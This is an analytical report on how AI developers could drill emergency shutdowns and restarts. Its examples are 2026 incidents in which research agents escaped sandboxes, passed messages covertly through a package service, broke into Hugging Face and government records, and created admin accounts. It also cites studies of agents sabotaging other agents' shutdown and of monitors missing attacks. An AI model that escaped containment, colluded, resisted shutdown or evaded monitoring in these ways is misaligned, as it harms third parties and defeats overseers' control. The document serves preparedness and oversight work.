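So far the public has only the company's word for the 35 seconds. CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent results on how Control Room performs under different conditions, and no count of how often staff have used it. The yearly test could supply such results, especially if the company also deliberately switches off the central service to see whether inference stops. California's governor has asked a panel to recommend emergency shutdown mechanisms whose effectiveness outsiders would continually verify, and the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to have such a mechanism. Axios reports that researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them, and a test on a cooperative model can't settle that, even if outsiders verify the result.

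Before anyone repairs anything, engineers preserve the evidence by copying the model's weights, the agents' memory and the logs to storage that nobody can overwrite. They also record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the file does. Opening the copy of the weights should require two people.

Preserving evidence conflicts with the instinct to restore service quickly. OpenAI describes an outage in which a routine system update cut many of its machines off from the network, and engineers recovered by re-imaging them (installing a fresh copy of their software). That was reasonable for an ordinary fault, but after a suspected loss of control it could erase the only record of what an agent did. The test director can check whether anyone starts to re-image a machine before the copies are complete.

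### Agents that work in groups

A company that has stopped each of its agents separately may still fail to stop them together. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes a stand-down drill, in which an organisation tells an agent to stand down, then checks that the agent is doing nothing and can no longer access any systems. The organisation must run the drill while its agents are working as a team. The article's main example is the attack on Hugging Face, in which roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

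Probability alone makes larger groups harder to stop. If each agent obeys 99.9 per cent of orders, and their failures are independent, a group of 20 will stop completely 98 per cent of the time, but a group of 1,200 will do so only 30 per cent of the time.

Agents in a group may also respond to each other's shutdown. Amelie Knecht and three colleagues tested 17 models for this in *Shutdown Sabotage Propensities in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Financial Express reports that agents interfered with another agent's shutdown in 38.3 per cent of runs with several agents, compared with 8.4 per cent in control experiments. These rates come from controlled experiments and don't predict how often agents would interfere in ordinary work, but the difference between them is a good reason not to rely on tests of single agents.

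To run a stand-down drill, the company gives a group of agents an ordinary shared task in an isolated copy of their working environment. Partway through, it orders one agent to stop, then half of the group, then all of it. After each order, observers check four things:

- whether any agent that received the order used a tool after the deadline;
- whether it could have done so, which a security engineer tests by trying its credentials;
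- whether its unfinished work passed to another agent;
- whether the sub-agents it started have stopped as well.

Good teams of agents are often designed to hand over unfinished work when a member fails, so a handover isn't necessarily misconduct. To stop the work itself, the company has to cancel the task as well as shut down the agent.

Homeland Security News Wire recommends giving agents no system access until an organisation is sure that they will obey an order to stop. No drill can provide that certainty. A company can be much surer that it has cut off an agent's tools, so passing the test should require the cutoff, with obedience treated as a useful extra. *AI Security Priorities* gives some support for this emphasis, since the leaders it surveyed ranked frameworks for agents' permissions third in importance among the field's priorities.

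### Working without the model

Once the model is off, the company has to function without it for long enough to encounter real problems, perhaps a full working day. This part matters more each year. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. Its engineers presumably also use Claude to find faults in that code, even if they understand it well. A shutdown would take away their usual diagnostic tool just when they needed to restart complicated systems they hadn't written by hand.

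The test should therefore include a fault. The director introduces an error into a copy of recent model-written software, and engineers have to find it, fix it and restore the service without the model. They should first try without any AI. If they fail, they can try again with a model from another company, and the report records both attempts. If only the second attempt succeeds, the company depends on a competitor's model for recovery and needs a contract with that competitor.

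The company must also decide which code to trust. Suppose it merges 1,000 changes a week, its model writes 80 per cent of them, and staff suspect the model's work over the past four weeks. They have 3,200 changes to review. If one person can carefully read 20 a day, eight people will need four working weeks. The company can shorten this by labelling each change with the model that wrote it and starting with the most sensitive systems, or it can go back to the code from before the suspect period. Engineers should decide between these options in a drill, when they have time to check whether any labels are missing.

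Amazon's cloud business has published advice on keeping a company running when its agents fail, AWS's *AGENTOPS07-BP04 Implement break-glass operational runbooks*. "Break-glass" refers to emergency procedures, by analogy with a fire alarm. The most common and most dangerous mistake, it warns, is to store runbooks in systems that depend on the infrastructure that has failed. Each runbook should have offline copies and contain:

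- the conditions that trigger it, such as an error rate above 50 per cent for 15 minutes;
- the steps to carry out by hand, and how long they should take;
- the credentials they require;
- main and backup contacts;
- the criteria for returning to automatic operation.

AWS also warns against procedures that only one or two people know how to carry out. The director can test for this by sending the company's best infrastructure engineer home on the morning of the drill. Missing tools are harder to replace than a missing engineer. OpenAI reported that recovery from its network outage took longer because it lacked break-glass tools for restoring the connections. Its engineers knew what was wrong with the machines but had no quick way to reach them.

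Operators of electricity grids prepare for a related problem, restarting a grid that has lost all its power, which they call a black start. Most large power stations need electricity to start up, so operators keep a few that can start by themselves, often hydroelectric plants or ones with diesel generators, and use these to start the others. They reconnect customers in blocks, because too much demand at once would bring the grid down again.

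An AI developer should likewise know which of its systems can start without the others. Companies often find circular dependencies. For example, the password service may need the deployment software, which may need an agent to approve changes, and that agent may need the password service. A diagram seldom shows every such loop, but a cold start exposes them quickly. Unlike a grid operator, who assumes that the first station to start is sound, the developer may be shutting down because it no longer trusts one of its components.

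Technology firms' disaster-recovery tests are a closer precedent, but most of them check whether a service keeps running when part of it fails. Google runs company-wide recovery tests, and Netflix wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that randomly switches off the company's servers. Stanford's yearly exercise succeeds when a service switches to its backup in the cloud, whereas a shutdown test fails if the model restarts on a backup. Companies that are good at keeping services running may therefore find a full shutdown unusually hard.

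### Restarting from a known-good state

Recovery planners set two targets. The recovery time objective is the longest the company is willing to go without a service. The recovery point objective is the most recent work it is willing to lose, measured in time. A developer might set a recovery time objective of one hour for customers, whom it can move to an older model, and three days for its research agents.

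For an ordinary power cut, the recovery point depends on how often the company saves its work. A training run that saves a checkpoint every four hours loses at most four hours. The company can lose far more if it can no longer trust its recent checkpoints. Suppose staff discover on the morning of 20 June that an agent with access to the training code began to misbehave on 8 June. The last checkpoint before that is from the evening of 7 June, and going back to it discards twelve and a half days of training, or 3 million chip-hours if the run uses 10,000 chips. The company needs to decide in advance whether it would accept such a loss, because an executive who first sees that figure during an emergency has a strong reason to decide that a later checkpoint is probably fine.

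A known-good state consists of an earlier version of the model and code that the company has evidence to trust, along with new credentials. Old credentials should never be restored. A version's age is not enough evidence on its own. The evidence should also include a fingerprint that matches one recorded at the time, logs from storage that the suspect agent could not change, and a fresh set of safety tests. A drill is also a good time to find out whether the last trusted model works with the last trusted code, because it may not.

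If a model's bad behaviour comes from something early in its training, every later checkpoint may share it, and the company then has to choose between restoring a much older model and making a long repair. In a drill, staff may be tempted to skip inspecting the candidate because everybody knows the model is harmless. The director can test whether they check by offering them a candidate with an incorrect fingerprint.

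The restart then goes in stages, each with its own criteria and a person who can refuse to continue:

| Stage | What returns | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging, monitoring and the stop mechanism | Engineers have tested the stop mechanism again |
| 2 | The model, without tools, for a few testers | It passes the safety tests and matches its fingerprint |
| 3 | Agents that can read but not change anything | Reviewers find nothing unexplained in a full day's records |
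| 4 | Agents with permission to make changes, one workload at a time | The owner of each workload shows why it is safe to resume |
| 5 | Customers, in blocks | Servers keep up with demand after each block |

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restarted in a similar way, first restoring a limited path for running code and then clearing each research workload individually. It also restored only limited access to a long-running model, after adding new evaluations and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). A company running a drill can shorten the stages, but it should go through all of them.

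The developer reconnects customers in blocks, as a grid operator reconnects towns, to avoid overloading the system. Many systems store the answers to common requests in a temporary cache so they don't have to repeat the work. After a shutdown the cache may be empty, so each request creates more work than usual, and impatient users resend their requests. ilert advises companies to watch for this, because a failing cache can send extra traffic to servers that are already overloaded.

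When the test ends, three people sign the record: the executive who ordered the stop, the head of security, and someone from outside the teams that build and sell the model. They state which layers the checkers verified, how long each took to stop, which customers were exempt, and what remains unproved. Zhang and colleagues report that, under China's emergency guidelines for generative AI services, recovery is the last of four phases and providers should assess their own responses afterwards. The outsider's signature makes such a self-assessment more believable, but the outsider needs the right to refuse to sign.

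### Cheaper tests and what they leave unproved

The most obvious objection to the test is its cost. If a company stops 100,000 chips for eight hours, and each would rent for $2 an hour, the idle time is worth $1.6 million. This illustrative figure excludes lost sales and staff time. A company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue could tolerate that cost once a year, but would find it hard to justify every month.

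Harm to users is a more serious objection, because they haven't agreed to the test. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at the security company Illumio says that workflows that rely on a model could be "disrupted overnight" if it suddenly became unavailable. Another executive expects smaller firms to suffer most, since they are more likely to depend on a single model. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* adds that a shutdown could interrupt critical services. The developer can reply that it is better for customers to discover their dependence in an announced test than in a real emergency. That is true of a marketing firm with a month's notice, but it doesn't justify cutting off a hospital.

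The test also creates risks. A restart can fail, and rotating credentials too quickly can lock out the people who need access. The complete list of systems, switches and accounts that planners compile would be valuable to an intruder, so they should store it offline, as they do the tabletop script.

A company can reduce all three problems by choosing a smaller test:

| Test | What the company does | What it leaves unproved |
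|---|---|---|
| Partial | Stops one layer, region or group of agents for real | That the layers stop together, and that work doesn't move to a part still running |
| Rotating | Stops a different part each time until it has covered them all | That everything can stop on the same day, and that parts tested earlier still work |
| Replica | Stops and restarts a complete but smaller copy, with simulated customers | That real credentials, partners and machines behave the same way at full scale |

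AWS recommends something close to a replica test every six months, with operators carrying out manual procedures away from live systems. A replica is the only one of the three that rehearses the whole sequence, and the safest place to practise stopping everything at once. But engineers build it from what they know about the real system, so it will lack forgotten servers and unlisted accounts.

Rotation finds those, but its results go out of date. If a company tests one of six layers every two months, each result is almost a year old before the company tests that layer again, and the software will have changed many times by then. Grid operators accept a similar compromise when they test the stations that would have to start first after a blackout, without blacking out a country for practice.

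A reasonable programme would stop internal agents and training runs and disable the agents' credentials for real every year, since no customer loses service and a misbehaving research agent can do severe damage. It would rehearse the full sequence on a replica and stop public access one region at a time. The company could then claim that it has stopped each layer, but not that it has stopped all of them together at full scale. To claim that, it would have to stop them all together at least once, and the least disruptive time is before a new model's release, when no customer depends on the model yet.

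## What AI developers promise, and how they responded to the incidents of 2026

A few AI developers have promised in writing to hold drills, but the public knows very little about any they have held and much more about real emergencies. In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. OpenAI's long published account of how its staff responded in the best-known case is a better guide to readiness than the developers' promises.

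### Drill clauses in safety frameworks

At least three developers have included drills in a safety framework. In its first framework, from December 2023, OpenAI recommended safety drills at least once a year. Anthropic promised readiness exercises in earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and the chipmaker NVIDIA's framework refers to regular safety drills. These clauses are so brief that a company could satisfy them with an hour's discussion each year.

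OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced those documents. OpenAI was on the second version of its framework by December 2025, and Anthropic rewrote its policy as version 3.0 in February 2026. Each promise is a current commitment only if the version now in force repeats it. When METR compared twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025, drills were not among the nine common elements it identified.

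Promises to stop are much more common. Eight of the twelve companies set conditions for halting a model's development, and nine for halting its deployment. But Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have since weakened or dropped their pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Some of them now make a pause depend on what competitors do. In an emergency, an executive who wants to stop a model may therefore first have to establish how far behind competitors are. If a company's framework contains such a condition, planners should make participants apply it in the quarterly tabletop.

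It is also not always clear who would give the order. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the chief executive made day-to-day decisions and the board could overrule him, according to Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The Future of Life Institute could not tell which internal body at Google DeepMind can halt a deployment independently of the executives. A company may have settled this privately, and a tabletop exercise in which players write down who would give the order would show whether it has.

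### What companies disclose about their exercises

Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu AI, has made the clearest claim to have held a live drill. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute, the company said it had conducted at least one full live emergency drill or simulation in the previous 12 months. It also said it had a written emergency plan for AI safety incidents, with a threshold for triggering the plan, a named incident commander and a 24/7 duty roster. Z.ai also reported that it could roll back a deployed model worldwide within 12 hours.

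The company reported all of this itself. It has not published the plan, and its survey answer gives no scenario, result or list of faults found. In the July 2025 edition of the same indicator, the Future of Life Institute found no control plan or safeguards at the company. The company may have done new work since then, or it may only have answered the survey more fully.

The Summer 2026 edition credits Z.ai with "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure" but gives it an F for existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of very capable AI. The Future of Life Institute notes that Z.ai has no published safety framework and that its rating largely reflects Chinese regulation. A company can be well prepared for an outage or a scandal over harmful content and still have no plan for a model that undermines control. Western companies with detailed frameworks have disclosed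 less about live drills, so the length of a company's framework is a poor indicator of how much it drills.

OpenAI has confirmed that it holds some kind of exercise, which sounds like a tabletop. A spokesperson told Axios in October 2026 that "teams discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Ya Libnan's repost of the report. The statement doesn't include how often the exercises take place, whether executives attend, or what the company has changed as a result. Anthropic declined to comment.

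NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* and Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* carry the same statement, but both take it from Axios, so they don't independently confirm it. The scenarios in the Axios report include a swarm of agents escaping from an internal test and a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios that they expect a major event within six to twelve months. The planning described in the report is mostly for the political aftermath. Engineers may be rehearsing too without the report mentioning it, since Axios was writing about politics and companies have little reason to volunteer details of their shutdown procedures.

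Anthropic has disclosed more about how it tests its automated monitoring than about how it tests its staff. Axios reports that the company ran 40 simulated attacks past its monitor ten times each. The monitor missed 20 of the attacks every time, caught eight every time, and caught the other 12 between one and nine times. Anthropic's figure of 50 per cent caught must therefore count every attack caught at least once in ten tries. The monitor's average success rate on a single try was between 23 and 47 per cent. This lower figure is the relevant one because a real attack may happen only once.

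METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which the company has patched. These tests are valuable, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a poor result. They would become drills if the company also timed its staff's response to alerts.

### Three incidents as unplanned tests

A real incident tests the same things as a drill, without a script or a no-fault rule. The table sets out three from 2026.

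| Incident | Detection | Decision | Notification | Restart | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Staff saw early signs in late May; OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | 27 June: let the test run on. 20 July: block the test entirely | Hugging Face on 20 July, the public on 21 July | Largest training run on 28 August | Another research model reached the internet on 20 September |
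| OpenAI's models enter Australian Medicare records, reportedly on 18 June | By OpenAI, apparently not by the Australian authorities | Unclear | Australian government, reportedly on 10 September | Unclear | Models also tried the databases of other agencies |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | By a review that Anthropic began after OpenAI's disclosure in July | Halt cyber evaluations | The public on 30 July | After new safeguards | Three breaches before anyone noticed |

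Most of the weaknesses in these cases can be matched with a drill that might have exposed them. Each match below is an inference, and an easy one to make when the outcome is known. A drill in the spring of 2026 would have helped only if its planners had thought of a suitable scenario and the company had then fixed the weaknesses the drill exposed.

### The warnings at OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability in an environment meant to isolate them. They found that an internal service for supplying software packages also let them leave messages for each other and reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that an internal team had observed both kinds of behaviour by late May, about seven weeks before the company understood what was happening.

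On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, responders traced the activity to the hacking test and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

This was a failure of judgement, because the alert arrived and people read it and explained it correctly. The explanation may have reassured them, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to hack. The first inject of the Heron scenario presents the same difficulty. A quarterly tabletop might have exposed the problem if the facilitator had asked what an agent in a hacking test would have to do before someone stopped it. Other developers can now use the real case in a tabletop, giving players only what the responders knew on 27 June and ten minutes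 to decide.

By 5 July the agents had overloaded the package service until it stopped working. Responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. Much of their response was good practice. On the same day they took the service offline, preserved its storage as evidence and revoked the agents' credentials, and on 6 July they told the software's maker about the vulnerability.

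But the leaders handling the incident did not know about the message board, although a team had seen it in late May and responders had identified it again only eight days earlier. Without that knowledge, they saw the evidence as a fault in one service, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had found another way to the internet and rebuilt their message board, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

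The half-yearly red-team exercise is the closest match for this weakness. In OpenAI's case, its report clock would have run for weeks. The exercise ends with a second attack by the red team, which is also relevant to the restart of 7 July. A red team might have missed the second route, which relied on a previously unknown flaw, but it would have been more likely to find it than a company that had closed one route and resumed work.

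OpenAI already had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, and now says it is strengthening both the plan and "how we put it into practice". The incident is therefore good evidence that parts of a response can fail without anyone noticing, which is one premise of the case for drilling. The title of IANS Research's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) reflects a similar view. The incident provides much less evidence about whether drills work. OpenAI's spokesperson did not say when the company began its preparedness exercises, so outsiders cannot tell whether the staff on duty on 27 June had ever taken part in one.

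### What OpenAI has changed

OpenAI has announced clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who may stop a run or approve its restart. It has also connected its monitors, which read the models' written reasoning, to automatic alerts that page researchers and security engineers. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

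The 30-minute rule is an improvement because it makes pausing the default when staff are unsure. Previously, a run continued unless someone made the case for stopping it. Whether the rule would have changed the decision of 27 June depends on how staff had classified the alert. The alarm was not false, so the rule would have required a pause if the alert had been classified among the most severe, the only ones it covers. A network scan during a hacking test might not have qualified. The key decision now comes earlier, when someone assigns the severity, so a tabletop should test that step.

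OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors were not running on these evaluations at the time. The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this type of behaviour after studying the incident, so their performance on this case may overstate how well they would detect other misconduct. The earlier alerts also show that paging someone is only the first step in a response. A fairer test would have a red team invent a different kind of misconduct, run it unannounced, and measure how quickly both the monitor and the people respond.

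### Tracing the attack and stopping the models

According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and ended it two days later. It announced the incident on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's staff connected the two events only after another alert, on 19 July, about unusual activity in their own systems. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored outside the company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI told Hugging Face of its likely involvement the same day, and OpenAI (2026) disclosed it publicly on 21 July. Almost all of the nine-day delay after the attack began was the time OpenAI took to recognise it.

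In the Heron tabletop, a cloud supplier's question arrives at the end of the afternoon, when the players already suspect their own agent. A harder version, based on the July events, would open with news of an attack on a business partner, when the players have no reason to connect it with an internal test. The planners could then measure how long the players take to ask whether their own company might be responsible.

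Stopping the models took longer than finding them. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by the agents and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the responsible family of research models. On 25 July, the company stopped all training and inference related to the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July, it shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which had been running with little traffic.

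The yearly shutdown test is designed to find leftover copies like that last checkpoint. It came from a family of models that had broken into another company, and it remained available to run for up to six days after the reported shutdown. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it did any harm. If engineers had tested a full shutdown of one model family the previous year and compared their list with the activity on the chips, they might have discovered then that the list was incomplete.

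The agents had also reached systems that an investigation depends on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they could read 956 stored secrets at OpenAI, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. Access to those credentials does not mean the agents used them to tamper with records, but it makes missing logs plausible enough to include in a tabletop.

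Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI. The company commissioned an independent analysis from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, but asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period covers what the agents did, but not the decision of 27 June or the response after 19 July, which matter most for readiness. OpenAI's account includes several facts that embarrass the company, which makes it more believable, but no one has published an independent check of the reasons behind those decisions.

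OpenAI was slower to explain what happened than Hugging Face, the victim. In late July, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasted the two companies' disclosures. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August, which many companies would never have done.

### Breaches that nobody had noticed

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check whether its own models had ever escaped from a test. It found that several Claude models had reached the internet from supposedly sealed environments and broken into three organisations, beginning as early as April, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*. One model planted harmful code in a software repository and tried to access money without authorisation. Meta has also said that its models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

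Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing what it found. But by then about three months had passed since the first breach, and the review might never have happened if another company's agents had not been caught. Decision-making drills would not have helped here, because a company can't respond to an incident it doesn't know about.

EDRM reported that Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures. The relevant precaution is the isolation check before the half-yearly red-team exercise, which has a good chance of finding a badly configured environment. A company could also search its old test records every year for contact with the outside world, without waiting for a competitor to disclose a problem.

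The Australian case is the least well documented. The Western Journal, a partisan American outlet citing The Atlantic, reports in *Top Executives Meet to Prepare for 'Catastrophic AI Event' Viewed as 'Inevitible'* that OpenAI models got into government records in the database of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The models also reportedly tried to enter the databases of at least three other government agencies. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, indicated in public testimony that the Australian authorities would probably never have known if the company had not told them.

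If the reported dates are right, 84 days passed between the access on 18 June and the notice to the government on 10 September. That delay is hard to judge without knowing when OpenAI discovered the access. If it found out in early September, it was slow to detect the access, and the most relevant drill is a red-team exercise in which agents leave traces outside the company for staff to find. If it already knew in July, it was slow to notify the government, a step staff rehearse in the last inject of the tabletop. The access came about three weeks after OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Escalating that sooner might have prevented the access, although the two events may have had different causes.

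Notifying affected organisations also now takes more work than the Heron scenario allows for. Since July, OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If each notice took two hours to check and write, a hundred of them would occupy one person for five working weeks. A facilitator could end the tabletop with a list of forty affected organisations instead of one supplier, and ask the group which to call first.

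### The pauses and the restarts

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work over safety concerns in the summer of 2026 and resumed it after adding safeguards. Anthropic halted its external cyber evaluations and paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

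Despite the weakened pledges, both companies paused part of their work on their own for a few weeks. Axios describes the usual objection to doing this, which is that a company that stops alone may fall behind its competitors. Both companies paused under intense public attention after an embarrassing incident, so the pauses are weak evidence that either would stop because of an internal test result that nobody outside had seen. OpenAI was, however, also responding to one such result, which concerned the abilities of its forthcoming Astra model.

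On 20 September, 23 days after the largest run restarted, another OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI had warned of this risk in its August report, which said that fast-moving systems develop accidental security gaps and need continual testing. The company responded more firmly this time, containing the incident and pausing both the training of its most capable models and much of their internal use.

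OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before the restart, teams of AI agents tried to break out of the rebuilt environment. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. The company fixed the flaws the agents had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

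The two restarts make a useful comparison:

| | July restart | October restart |
|---|---|---|
| Time from stop to restart | 2 days | 11 days |
| What OpenAI fixed | The known route, the exposed credentials and the damaged service | Flaws found by agents trying to escape, as well as the known error |
| Internet access | Indirect access through the package service remained possible | Blocked for frontier training |
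| What followed | Agents were back on the internet within about a day | OpenAI reported on 23 October that training had resumed |

The October restart was close to the staged recovery rehearsed in the yearly test, since both include a new attack on the safeguards before the models return. It also suggests that a similar effort in July might have found the second route, although OpenAI's agents were probably better at finding flaws by October. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using the company's strongest models for this work. A developer has much weaker grounds for restarting if it can't test its defences with a model at least as capable as the one it wants to contain.

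OpenAI reports that its agents found no route to the internet that they could trivially exploit while hiding the activity from its monitors. That does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit. In a separate pilot review earlier in the year, the results of which were published on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. An agent could have used one of them to keep hundreds of its actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times notes that they had not verified the fixes. Verification would take little work compared with the original review, and it is the step that after-action processes most often omit.

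In November OpenAI said it had held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. That wording does not make clear whether anyone outside management can block a restart. The next tabletop could settle this by having the advisory group object to a restart and seeing whether it goes ahead.

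Reports of a failed kill switch at a start-up add little so far. Tom's Hardware mentions in a single sentence that the switch did not stop a rogue agent and that the company had to pause its testing. The article doesn't name the company or explain how the switch failed. The case would be important evidence about adversarial systems if the agent evaded a working switch, but if the switch was never connected properly, the failure would be an ordinary fault that a shutdown test would find quickly.

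## Whether drills improve a real response, and how often to hold them

Rehearsing an emergency should help an organisation handle a real one better, but this is harder to prove than that drills find faults or that people do better in the next drill. The research comes mostly from hospitals and public health agencies, because no AI developer appears to have published results from a series of drills.

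### Finding faults and learning from them

The strongest evidence is that drills find faults. Skryabina, a British public-health researcher, led a 2017 review of 86 studies of health emergency exercises. The studies most often reported that exercises helped organisations find gaps in their plans and gave them a chance to share lessons. However, the quality of such research is often poor. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies, only six of which gave enough information to meet more than half of the quality criteria.

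*Using exercises to improve public health preparedness* reports that participants in exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa gave their lowest ratings to the exercises' ability to identify key gaps. The format may matter, since exercises in which people act under pressure have exposed errors that discussions missed.

It is less clear that people or organisations do better in later drills. *Use of Simulation in Full-Scale Exercises for Response to Disasters* (Pek, Quah and colleagues, 2023) screened 5,488 articles and found 20 usable studies, none of them a controlled experiment. Fifteen measured learning, for example by checking whether responders followed protocols or sorted casualties correctly. Only two exercises included measurements both before and after, which are needed to tell whether participants improved or were already competent. *Identifying what components of full-scale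 emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* (Waring, Moisi and colleagues, 2024) found that researchers had done little systematic work on whether full-scale exercises develop knowledge and skills.

Airlines and nuclear power stations can measure improvement more easily, because they can put a crew through the same simulated emergency twice and score both attempts. But their equipment changes more slowly than an AI developer's, so what their crews learn in a simulator probably stays useful for longer. A better simulator score is also only indirect evidence of how a crew would perform in a real accident.

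### A bombing two months after an exercise

The most informative study of a real response concerns the Manchester Arena bombing, which killed 22 people on 22 May 2017. Two months earlier, the city's health services had held two mass-casualty exercises, a tabletop called Exercise Elsa and a real-time simulation called Exercise Socrates. For *The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (2020), Skryabina, Betts and colleagues surveyed 86 health workers, nearly all of whom had responded to the bombing, and interviewed 21 of them.

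The researchers compared 36 people who had taken part in a recent exercise with 50 who had not. Only one of 18 ratings differed clearly between the groups. Those who had taken part felt better prepared by their training (3.61 against 3.06 on average, p = 0.001). They did not rate their own performance or their organisation's command and coordination significantly higher. The paper calls its findings "strong objective evidence" that training and exercises improved the response, but this overstates them, because every measure was someone's opinion of their own work or their employer's.

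Even so, the survey could have missed a benefit. Both exercises tested a new plan for distributing casualties among hospitals, and managers chose to use it on the night partly because Socrates had given them confidence in it. Any benefit from the plan would have reached everyone, including the 50 people in the comparison group. Interviewees also described specific changes, such as a better procedure for supplying blood and a surgeon's decision to keep operating theatres free for head injuries. These accounts are more persuasive than the ratings because they explain how an exercise could have changed what people did.

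Socrates seems to have helped a larger share of its participants than Elsa did. Of the respondents who had attended Socrates, 86 per cent said it had made a difference to their response, compared with 38 per cent for Elsa. The Elsa figure is only five people out of 13, and some respondents had attended both, so the comparison doesn't prove that tabletops are less useful.

This exercise was also unusually likely to help, because it simulated a similar attack in the same city and participants still remembered it well. One interviewee, who panicked briefly before finding her instructions and setting up the control room, didn't know whether she would have done as well six months after the exercise. An AI developer is unlikely to rehearse an incident so similar to the one it eventually faces.

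There is little other evidence about real emergencies. Only one of the 20 studies in Pek and colleagues' review measured behaviour and patients' outcomes in a real emergency, a school shooting in Colorado six months after a full-scale exercise. Countries that had held joint exercises before the 2009 influenza pandemic reported that these had improved their response, but again they were judging themselves. *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* notes that large emergencies are too rare for researchers to collect much data.

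### Faults that nobody fixed

The police response to the same bombing was much worse, although an exercise had exposed one of its main weaknesses a year earlier. In May 2016, Exercise Winchester Accord simulated a terrorist attack on a Manchester shopping centre. The force duty officer, the inspector who takes charge at the start of a major incident, was overwhelmed, and the inquiry into the bombing called this a "significant missed opportunity" to plan, according to the Jersey Evening Post's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. An official inspector warned an assistant chief constable of the same risk that year. On the night of the bombing, the duty officer again had too much to do.

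Greater Manchester Police later admitted that it had not acted on what it learned from earlier exercises. It had left a serious problem unfixed for twelve months, whereas the hospitals had fixed several small ones within two. Winchester Accord had already exposed the police's problem, so holding it more often would have achieved little unless the duty officer also got more help.

Hurricane Pam, a 2004 simulation in which officials planned for a catastrophic hurricane in southeast Louisiana, shows how a lack of money can weaken both an exercise and its follow-up. Senator Susan Collins, who led the later Senate investigation, said that FEMA had reduced the funding, so the participants simulated a less severe storm and left out the evacuation they had intended to practise (*Funding shortfalls cited for setbacks in storm response drill*, Government Executive, 2006). The organisers postponed a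 follow-up session until July 2005, a month before Hurricane Katrina.

State and local officials replied that they had used ideas from Pam and that these had reduced the damage. That may be true, but a House of Representatives report found that the authorities had not fully implemented Pam's lessons when Katrina struck, according to PBS (2006). The Senate's report, *Hurricane Katrina*, concluded that Pam and other planning exercises had put officials on notice of what such a storm could do. A developer's board should expect a similar judgement if the company records a fault in a drill and doesn't fix it, because the company could no longer claim ignorance and the drill would have made no one safer.

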